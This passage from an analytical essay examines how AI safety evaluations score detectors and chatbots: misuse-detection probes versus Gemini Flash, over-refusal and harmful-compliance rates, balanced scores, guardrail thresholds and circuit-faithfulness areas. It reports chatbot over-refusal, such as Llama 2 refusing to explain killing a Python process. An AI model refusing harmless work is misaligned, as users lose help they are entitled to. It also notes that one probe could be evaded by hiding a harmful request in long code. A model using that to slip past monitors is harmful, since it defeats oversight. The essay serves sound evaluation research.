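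Only one of the probes had seen long prompts in training, because including them made training about 22 times as expensive.

### Choosing the thresholds

Flash answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to set. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They also trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the same data.

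The paper's overview lists validation data for only two of the nine sets, ordinary short requests and short attacks. An appendix gives validation counts for five more, so it isn't clear which sets determined the thresholds. Neither list includes the harmless security questions, so their weight of 2 affects a detector's final score but not its threshold.

The validation data differ from the test data on purpose. For example, the ordinary short requests in the test are all about coding, which those used for validation never involve. Some thresholds set on the validation data worked poorly on the test data. One probe flagged 1.1% of the ordinary short requests in the test and 82% of the ordinary long ones.

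### How the totals add up

The published formula multiplies each error rate by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Applied directly to Flash's nine error rates, this gives about 3.1%, not 2.04%. The published figure appears if we first average the rates within each of the three groups:

(50 × 0.495% + 2 × 16.88% + 5 × 11.51%)/57 = 2.04%

With a weight of 1 for misses, the same method gives 1.32%, which also matches. It reproduces both published totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro too, 2.21% and 0.94%, so the researchers almost certainly calculated their totals this way.

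Averaging first means the five attack sets share a weight of 5, so each counts for 1/57 of the total. The two sets of ordinary requests share a weight of 50, so each counts for 25/57.

### What the weights say about a miss

The weights of 50 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss apply to error rates. When attacks are rare, a 1% false alarm rate produces far more errors than a 1% miss rate, so the weights don't imply that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss.

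To find the cost ratio, compare the weighted error with the expected cost per request. Leaving the security questions aside, the weighted error is proportional to

50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate

Provost and Fawcett's formula for expected cost multiplies the FPR by (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm and the miss rate by p × cost of a miss, where p is the base rate. The two measures always rank detectors in the same order if the ratio between the two multipliers is the same in both. That requires

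cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (5/50) × (1 − p)/p

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000. The earlier weight of 1 gives about 200.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Miss weight of 5: a miss is as bad as | Miss weight of 1: a miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 false alarms | 2 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
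| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The researchers say they weight ordinary traffic heavily because attacks are rare and because they want to almost never flag an ordinary request. Each weight therefore combines the base rate of attacks with how much the researchers want to avoid false alarms. They don't state a base rate, so readers can't work out from the weights alone how many false alarms they would accept to stop one attack.

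The weight of 2 is just as hard to interpret. If a false alarm does equal harm on a security question and on an ordinary request, weights of 2 and 50 imply that security questions make up about 4% of harmless traffic. If security questions make up 1% instead, the weights imply that a false alarm on one is about four times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary request. The researchers say that an occasional false alarm on security questions is acceptable, but the low weight doesn't necessarily mean that each one counts for little.

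### Why Flash moved from eighth to first

The researchers raised the weight on misses because the earlier weight seemed to lead to few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. The earlier weights set a low standard. A detector that flags nothing has a weighted error of 1/53, or 1.9%, and five of the 15 detectors did worse than that. With a miss weight of 5, the weighted error of flagging nothing is 8.8%, and only two of the 16 detectors did worse.

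The researchers changed the weights in reaction to results, not because they had a new estimate of how bad a missed attack is. But they disclosed the change and published both rankings, and the new weights favoured prompted language models over the researchers' own probes.

Two things changed between the rankings. The new weights count misses more heavily, and the researchers also chose the probes' thresholds again, while Flash's decisions stayed the same. The published error rates let us separate the two effects for the probe that led under the earlier weights:

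| Detector | Weighted error, 1:2:50 | Weighted error, 5:2:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold chosen for 1:2:50 | 0.87% | 2.91% |
| Probe, threshold chosen for 5:2:50 | about 1.4% | 2.74% |
| Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

At its stricter threshold, the probe beats Flash under the earlier weights and loses to it under the new ones, so changing the weights is enough to reverse the order. Choosing a new, looser threshold recovers only a little of the loss. At that threshold, the probe would have lost to Flash under both weightings, though only narrowly under the earlier one.

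The ranking of these two settings relative to Flash changes when the weight on misses rises above about 2.3. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that weight makes one miss count as much as about 460 false alarms. An operator who knew whether the right figure was closer to 200 or 1,000 would know which of the two detectors to prefer.

Flash's lead also depends on the weight of 2. Flash flagged 14% of the short security questions and 20% of the longer security conversations. If that weight were 5, Flash's weighted error would be about 2.8%, higher than the figure of about 2.6% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the probe trained on long prompts.

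None of these totals includes the cost of running the detector. Gao's formula for the value of an alarm system with declared costs subtracts the cost of the monitor as well as the cost of false alarms. A probe is far cheaper to run than Flash, so Google's researchers also plotted weighted error against cost. They found that a probe passing only its uncertain cases to a language model could make fewer weighted errors than the language model alone. Google has since used its research on probes to help protect Gemini in live use.

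### A probe that misses long attacks

A plain attention probe ranked third under the earlier weights, with a weighted error of 0.94%, but it missed 92% of the long attacks. Anyone who knew this could get past it by pasting a harmful request into a large body of code.

| Error rate, thresholds chosen for 1:2:50 | Leading probe | Plain attention probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
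| False alarms, ordinary long requests | 0.37% | 0.00% | 0.74% |
| Missed short attacks | 17.6% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 14.7% | 92.2% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 41.3% | 59.9% | 13.5% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 6.2% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Missed story attacks | 69.8% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 0.87% | 0.94% | 1.32% |

The plain attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so it has the same weakness as the averaging probe in Anthropic's tests. The leading probe averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest result.

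Under the earlier weights, missing every long attack instead of none adds only 0.38 points to the total, as much as a 0.8-point rise in the false alarm rate on ordinary long requests. The plain probe benefited from rarely flagging anything in a long prompt, because it raised no false alarms there. The new weights penalise its misses more heavily and put it ninth, at 3.53%, but an operator would still have to look at the separate rates to see where the misses are.

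The average weights the five kinds of attack as if they were equally common, but attackers can choose the kind that works. One alternative is to judge a detector by its worst result. Google's researchers did something like this when they designed new probes with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. They scored each design by its largest weighted error, with a weight of 4 on missed short and long attacks and up to 200 on false alarms. This rule would give the plain attention probe a score of 3.69 and the leading probe 0.71 on the test results in the table, although their averages are almost equal.

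The worst-case rule also has a drawback, since a single small or badly labelled test set can determine the whole score, and improving the detector on other test sets doesn't raise it.

### How firm is the ranking?

The researchers warn that most of the error bars overlap in their plot of cost against weighted error. The bars for probes show how much the result might change if someone trained another 100 versions and picked the best on validation data, while those for Flash show only the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases.

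Luck in training matters a good deal. For at least three kinds of probe, the best of the 100 versions had a weighted error below 2% on the test data, which would have beaten Flash, but selection on the validation data didn't pick out those versions. In simulated repeats of the selection, the design that the researchers chose for further work beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time, so the order among the leading designs is close to chance. The chosen design beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, so the comparison can still rule out weak designs.

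The heavy weight on ordinary traffic also makes the total sensitive to a few false alarms. The test had 812 ordinary long requests, and each additional false alarm among them adds about 0.05 points to the total. Three more false alarms would nearly close the gap between Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we infer the sizes of the two security sets from their percentages, the researchers' formula for language models gives Flash a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%. This interval includes the totals for both Pro and the probe trained on long prompts.

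### A limit on false alarms instead of weights

Google's researchers also tried a firm limit on false alarms, but found it confusing because a tiny change in a detector's false alarm rate could make its score jump. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used such limits in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for a probe on Beam, a Reflection AI model. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, and reported results for each test set separately.

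Setting a limit on false alarms avoids having to assign a weight to a miss, but the limit still implies a relative weight for the two errors. That weight can differ between detectors, which was Hand's complaint about the AUC. The false alarm rate can also exceed the limit on new data. With the threshold set for 5%, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test, 5.7% of harmless security requests from the CyberSecEval benchmark, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. With the threshold set for 1%, it flagged 2.0% of the harmless CyberSecEval requests, while a language model, Kimi K3, flagged 0.13%. The probe caught more of the harmful requests in that benchmark, 67.6% against 57.6%, but its false alarm rate was about 15 times as high.

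The ranking also changed with the test set. In long sessions with AI agents, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at the 5% setting and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On the isolated requests in CyberSecEval, Kimi K3 and two other language models had higher partial AUCs than the probe up to a false positive rate of 10%, although the probe had the highest full AUC. Combining the two tests into one score would require deciding how much isolated requests matter compared with agent sessions.

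An average can hide weak spots even within one test. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attackers had sought.

False alarms can be concentrated in the same way. Gao points out that a detector can meet an overall limit while flagging one group of harmless tasks far more often than the rest. A stricter rule would require every group to meet the limit, but Gao had too few cases in several groups to test it. Google would also have little data for this test. Its percentages suggest that it had only 61 harmless security conversations, barely more than the 59 needed to certify a 5% limit, and that Flash flagged 12 of them.

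## Scores that combine refusal and helpfulness

A chatbot's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it declines, and its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers. If we treat a refusal as flagging a request as harmful, the over-refusal rate is the false positive rate, and the harmful compliance rate is one minus the true positive rate. Together they give one point on an ROC plot, and a released model usually has only that point.

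### A threshold fixed in training

A filter gives each request a score, so its operator can move the threshold and trace the whole curve. A chatbot writes text instead, and its developers train it on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. This training sets how suspicious a request has to look before the model declines it, and users have no setting to change this.

This makes models hard to compare. As with Metz's radiologists, a model that refuses more harmful requests than another, but also more harmless ones, may just be more cautious.

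Researchers who can change a model's internal activations can get something like a curve by steering it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated the average difference between a model's activations on 32 prompts that called for refusal and on 32 harmless prompts. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes makes it refuse more. They tried several multiples on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

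| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 60 improves results on harmful prompts by five points but worsens them on harmless prompts by 74 points. These rates are not typical of the model, because half the prompts in each group were ones it normally gets wrong. Without steering, it should therefore refuse 50% of each group. That is hard to reconcile with the 25% refusal rate at a strength of 10, so the start of the curve is unclear.

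Joad and colleagues repeated this with directions from eleven kinds of request, such as requests for help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions differed, but the trade-off was much the same. With the crime direction at a strength of 30, the model refused 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, at a strength of 60, it refused 100% and 66%. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Training the model to refuse less might not move it along the same curve as steering does.

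### Two rates for 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the models are small, and all are well behind today's best. One of the four test sets, OR-Bench, has 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 harmful ones. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

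| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refuses two in five harmless prompts but still answers more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates is −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how often it answers harmful prompts.

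That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation in their published rates is about −0.40, so the models that refuse more harmless prompts do tend to answer fewer harmful ones, as we would expect if models differ partly in how cautious they are. But with only 20 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model matches or beats on both rates. On these figures, it contains only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Llama-3-8B is not on it because Qwen-2.5-32B refused far fewer harmless prompts and answered none of the 655 harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B answered two.

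When one model comes this close to making no errors, almost any score will rank it first. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, Mistral would make about 1,300 fewer needless refusals than Qwen and answer about 14 more harmful requests. Mistral is the better choice only if one harmful answer is less bad than about 94 needless refusals. This assumes the harmless requests look as risky as OR-Bench's.

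The harmful compliance rates are less reliable than the over-refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the judging with a second language model, and the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, a test set of hate speech and harmless statements about the same groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed most about answers that gave partial help or came with disclaimers. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge is better. The human reviewer reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50.

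Even two separate rates can hide large differences between the groups that prompts are about. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Airavata answered 4.2% of the harmful prompts overall but 9.0% of those about people with mental disabilities.

### The balanced score

A balanced safety score is the mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered:

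balanced score = (harmful refused + 100 − harmless refused)/2

The balanced score equals 100 minus the average of the harmful compliance and over-refusal rates. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) used it in *SLIM* to check a method for merging language models. Their main safety score was the percentage of harmful prompts refused, which gives 100 to a model that refuses everything. The balanced score gives that model 50, the same as a model that answers everything.

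The best argument for a combined score is that developers who tune a model only to refuse more harmful requests can succeed by making it useless, and may not notice if nobody measures over-refusal. A program that searches through many candidate models also needs one number to maximise. On the audit's figures, the balanced score ranks the worst model in the table last: Qwen-2.5-32B scores 99.9, Llama-3-8B 94.3, Mistral-7B 93.1, DeepSeek-R1-7B 85.0 and Airavata 73.8.

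But the score also gives one percentage point of over-refusal the same weight as one point of harmful compliance. It has the same formula as the AUC for a curve with a single corner, so if 100 requests in a million are harmful, one harmful answer again counts as much as 9,999 needless refusals. That number falls to 99 if one request in 100 is harmful, and to about 1.25 for the 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts that Jeong and colleagues used.

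Suppose a new model has an over-refusal rate of 3% and a harmful compliance rate of 5%. Its balanced score is 96.0, so it beats Llama-3-8B, although it answers about 17 times as many harmful requests. (Llama's rate comes from only two harmful answers. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.72%, the ratio would be about 7.)

In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, the new model would answer 5 of the harmful ones and Llama-3-8B about 0.3. Llama-3-8B would also refuse about 81,200 more harmless requests, or roughly 17,300 for each harmful answer it avoids. Few people would accept that tradeoff if the harmful requests were mostly for insulting jokes, but many would if they were for help with a nerve agent. The balanced score is higher for the new model in both cases.

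### SLIM's rankings under three safety scores

SLIM combines several specialised versions of one model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Jeong and colleagues tested it with eight versions, one of them trained for safety. SLIM measures each version alone and each equal mixture of two, 36 measurements in all, and uses the results to predict which weights will give the best overall score. The overall score is the mean of the scores for instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety.

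They compared 11 ways of choosing the weights on tests that had played no part in the choice. They then recalculated the overall score with the balanced safety score, and again with no safety score. These are the ranks of four of the methods with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Rank, main score | Rank, balanced safety | Rank, no safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 75.6% | 16.3% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
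| Evolutionary search, 200 measurements | 52.6% | 3.3% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of SLIM's 36 measured models | 67.3% | 13.2% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 48.4% | 5.0% | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 11 models, SLIM's merged model refused the most harmless prompts. It led on the main score because it also refused many harmful prompts, which outweighed its poor translation. On the balanced score, it still ranked first among methods limited to 36 measurements.

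Part of the change in rank comes from halving the weight on harmful refusal, not from over-refusal. Each point of harmful refusal adds 0.2 to the overall mean in the main score but only 0.1 in the balanced version, where harmless prompts make up the other half of the safety score. That halving alone would put evolutionary search about 0.7 points ahead of SLIM. The penalty for refusing harmless prompts adds another 1.3 points to the lead.

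With Gemma-2-9B, SLIM ranked fourth under either safety score and third when neither was used. Another method, which fitted the same kind of prediction to random mixtures, had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, at 66.6%. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 19.3%, and its balanced score of about 73.6 was tied for the lowest.

The weight given to safety in the overall score can also determine which model gets built. SLIM gave the safety-trained version 30% of the weight in the Llama merge. Jeong and colleagues calculated that if safety had counted half as much in the score, SLIM would have left that version out. They based this prediction on the 36 measurements and didn't test the resulting model.

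### Keeping the two scores apart

The alternative is to report both scores. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 14 models, in a test of requests that threaten national security or public safety. The test has 1,235 harmful prompts, most of them disguised with role-play or similar tricks, and each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, a request for a way to make an explosive is paired with a question about that explosive's properties and history.

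The risk score runs from 0 to 100. Judges check each answer against a list of up to seven kinds of harmful content written for that prompt, and the most dangerous items count three times as much as the least dangerous. A refusal scores zero. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model declines. Lee and colleagues keep the two scores separate so that a model can't look good by refusing everything.

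Their main finding shows why this matters. When they translated the prompts from English into Korean, the average risk score on tasks with no local references fell by about 10 points. On that number alone, the models look safer in Korean. But refusals of harmless prompts also rose. For the closed-source models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were:

| Language | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
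|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 7.0% | 77.1 |
| Korean | 65.9% | 11.3% | 77.3 |

The balanced score, which Lee and colleagues didn't use, hardly changes because the two increases nearly cancel out. Yet Korean users would get about 60% more needless refusals on such prompts. The change in the two rates looks like a move along one curve towards more caution.

Refusals don't explain the whole fall in risk. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean. The balanced score would not show this either, because it counts every answer to a harmful prompt as equally bad.

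### Borderline prompts and ordinary traffic

Tests of over-refusal mostly use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused and warned against harming any living being, "including a Python process". Such prompts expose a model's mistakes with fewer questions, but they overstate how often it would refuse in ordinary use, as do the harmless prompts in Anthropic's 2025 test.

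Al Hasan and Biswas also tested the models on BOLD, a set of 7,201 sentence openings from Wikipedia about people and groups. These prompts aren't designed to look dangerous, though they aren't ordinary traffic either.

| Model | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Over-refusal on BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 0.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 2.80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 8.87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.53% |

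No single factor would convert one column into the other, because Airavata's rate falls by a factor of 66 and Llama 2's hardly falls. If 1% of harmless requests resembled OR-Bench and the rest resembled BOLD, Airavata would refuse about 1.0% of all harmless requests and Llama-3-8B about 2.9%. Airavata would refuse fewer than Llama-3-8B as long as less than about 7% of harmless requests resembled OR-Bench.

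This changes how many needless refusals the balanced score equates with one harmful answer. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests are borderline and that the models never refuse the others. A point of over-refusal on the test is then about 100 needless refusals per million requests instead of 9,999. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the balanced score counts one harmful answer as equal to about 100 needless refusals. In the comparison with the invented model, Llama-3-8B would make only about 170 extra needless refusals for each harmful answer it avoids, down from 17,300. An operator can't work out these ratios without knowing how much traffic is borderline, and the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers block live requests isn't broken down that way.

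### A filter in front of the model

An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can put a separate filter in front of a chatbot. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Jev estimated how likely each request was to be harmful, and requests below the threshold went to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model. The test used 720 harmful prompts (520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

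Jev's average precision was 0.997, but 74% of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones would score about 0.74. Most of the harmful prompts were also easy to identify. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the harmful XSTest prompts and 0.14 for the harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts and 7.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts.

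Average precision also doesn't tell the operator where to set the threshold. These are the results for the whole system:

| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Threshold 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

"Answered" here means the system didn't refuse. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, a reviewer found 34 that were harmful.

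Jev's F1 as a detector of harmful prompts was highest, at 0.971, with a threshold of 0.60. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari scored the whole system's decisions and averaged the F1 for harmful and harmless prompts, the best threshold was 0.74. They warn that the threshold with the best F1 may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate. An operator who can refuse at most 4% of these harmless prompts needs a threshold of about 0.765, higher than both of those thresholds, while one who can refuse 10% can lower it to 0.51. F1 does not account for either limit, and the threshold that maximises it depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

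A more elaborate system blocked only the most suspicious requests outright. For requests in the middle range, it let the chatbot write an answer, which Jev then checked. This system answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. It answered more harmful prompts but refused fewer harmless ones than the simple filter did at a threshold of 0.5, so these two points alone couldn't show which system was better.

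Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted the simple filter's threshold until both systems refused 4.0% of harmless prompts. The simple filter then answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the elaborate system did. When they retuned the elaborate system's thresholds as well, it answered 3.9%, or about five fewer of the 720 harmful prompts than the simple filter.

That lead disappeared when the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The two systems performed equally well, and the elaborate one no longer used its second check. The thresholds were meant to limit refusals to 10% of harmless prompts, but both systems refused 14 of the 100 in the test.

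## Areas under circuit faithfulness curves

A circuit is the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Larger circuits usually preserve more of it, so a method for finding circuits produces a curve of behaviour recovered against circuit size. The leading benchmark reduces this curve to an area in two ways, and the method that ranks first can depend on which area is used.

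### Disabling the rest of the network

A language model consists of components such as attention heads, which move information between words. Each component receives the outputs of earlier ones through connections called edges. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study. A circuit keeps some of these edges and drops the rest.

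Dropping, or ablating, an edge means replacing the signal it carries. For example, the sentence "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers also run the model on a counterfactual sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John", and feed the signals from that run into every edge outside the circuit. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

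Let m be the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the full network and −2 with everything replaced. A circuit with an m of 1 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and one with an m of 7 has a faithfulness of 1.5. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that push towards the wrong answer. Values below 0 occur when the circuit does worse than the fully replaced network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports these negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because the sign carries information.

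### Deletion curves

Researchers were already using similar curves to test feature attributions, which score how much each word of an input influenced a model's output. They delete words from highest score to lowest and plot the fall in the model's confidence. If the attribution is good, confidence falls early, and the area under the curve summarises how early.

Joakim Edin and colleagues found in 2024 that these areas aren't comparable across models. The area depends on the model as well as the attribution. If a model loses confidence whenever any word is missing, its confidence will drop a lot even when the attribution is poor, while a robust model's confidence will drop only a little even when the attribution is good.

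The faithfulness ratio partly deals with this by fixing the fully replaced network at 0 and the full network at 1. But the ratio has no upper limit, and the highest values circuits reach still differ between models and tasks.

### CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods published in 2025, point out that researchers mean two things by a faithful circuit. Some want the part of the network responsible for doing the task well. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The benchmark has a score for each aim. With s as the share of edges kept, they are

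CPR = ∫ f(s) ds

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(s)| ds

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect recovery, and 0 is best.

Faithfulness at one size measures only one circuit, so Mueller and colleagues integrate faithfulness over circuit size to compare methods without letting a single arbitrary size decide the result. This is a good reason to integrate, since nobody knows in advance how large the right circuit is.

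*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine sizes at which each method must supply a circuit: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The full network is the tenth point, where f is 1 by definition. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them.

This rule gives a useless method some credit. If random circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%, the area under the line from there to the full network is still 0.25. Random circuits in GPT-2 do get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

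### Which methods came first

Most of the leading methods build on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each edge's signal would change the output. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the counterfactual input and the original. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG beat plain EAP and most other methods. They also found that choosing individual edges worked better than choosing whole components, and that counterfactual signals worked better than the other common replacements. A method that learns which edges to keep also did well.

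The 2025 shared task added eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and achieved the strongest CPRs. Another did especially well on CMD with a method that drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric.

The disagreement is plain in the results for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects:

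| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-filtered selection | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Plain EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Of these four methods, the one with the highest CPR has by far the worst CMD, at 0.45. The test set had only 50 questions, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.14 means little, but the difference between 0.45 and the other scores is large.

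Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which let them calculate an ordinary AUC for how well each method's importance scores separate the true circuit's edges from the rest. EAP-IG scored 0.81 when averaging over activations and 0.71 when averaging over inputs. Plain EAP scored 0.78 when signals were replaced with their averages, although on GPT-2 that version had a CMD of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for both versions of EAP-IG. Results from one purpose-built model can't settle which method is best, but they suggest that recovering behaviour is not the same as finding the right edges.

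### Overshooting and undershooting

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half. None of them matches the model, but the CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model at every size. The CMD is 0.5 because deviations above and below 1 both add to it.

CMD has the opposite weakness. It is 0.5 both for a method whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.5 and for one whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 0.5. Someone looking for the components that favour the right answer would much prefer the first method, and CPR separates the two.

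For any single curve, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. But on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2 2B, the published scores for EAP-IG, averaging over inputs, are a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If both scores came from the same circuits, the CMD would be at least 2.2.

The two scores come from different circuits. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain that CPR ranks edges by their signed importance, while CMD ranks them by absolute importance. The CPR circuits therefore favour edges that help the right answer, and the CMD circuits include edges that work against it. A method's two scores can differ because it measures the size of an edge's effect well but its direction badly. For example, plain EAP on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B has a CPR of 0.26, no better than that of random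 circuits, but a CMD of 0.15, far better than their 0.72.

Edin and colleagues designed GIM for cases where two attention scores bring in the same information. Removing either one changes little because the other compensates, so ordinary gradients underestimate the importance of both. GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods' CMD scores were comparable. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

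The description of GIM's circuits as more faithful is true in only one of the benchmark's two senses. Both averages are well above 1, so the circuits with the higher CPR exaggerate the model's preference more. That is desirable if the goal is to find the components that favour the right answer, but not if the goal is to reproduce the model.

Averaging over tasks also gives more weight to those on which circuits can overshoot by a lot. GIM's CPR ranged from 1.09 for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 to 3.54 for the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2. Its lead over EAP-IG was 0.10 on that arithmetic task and 1.31 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

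### Large circuits dominate the area

The benchmark's circuit sizes are closely spaced at the small end, but the area gives each one a weight according to the width of the axis around it. The table shows these weights, along with those from the same rule on a logarithmic axis:

| Share of edges kept | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.6% |
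| 0.5% | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

On the linear axis, circuits with at most 5% of the edges carry about 7% of the weight. Those with 20% or more carry about 85%, including a quarter for the full network, which is the same for every method.

Researchers who want to understand a circuit usually need a small one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 963 edges in the circuit that earlier researchers worked out for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, or about 3% of the network's edges. A circuit with half of the network's edges would have more than 16,000.

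A low CMD therefore tells us little about small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% on. Its CMD is 0.034, which rounds to the 0.03 that plain EAP and both versions of EAP-IG score on GPT-2. In fact, Wu and Barez found that an EAP-IG circuit of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the network, recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2's performance on this task, but we couldn't have learned that from the CMD.

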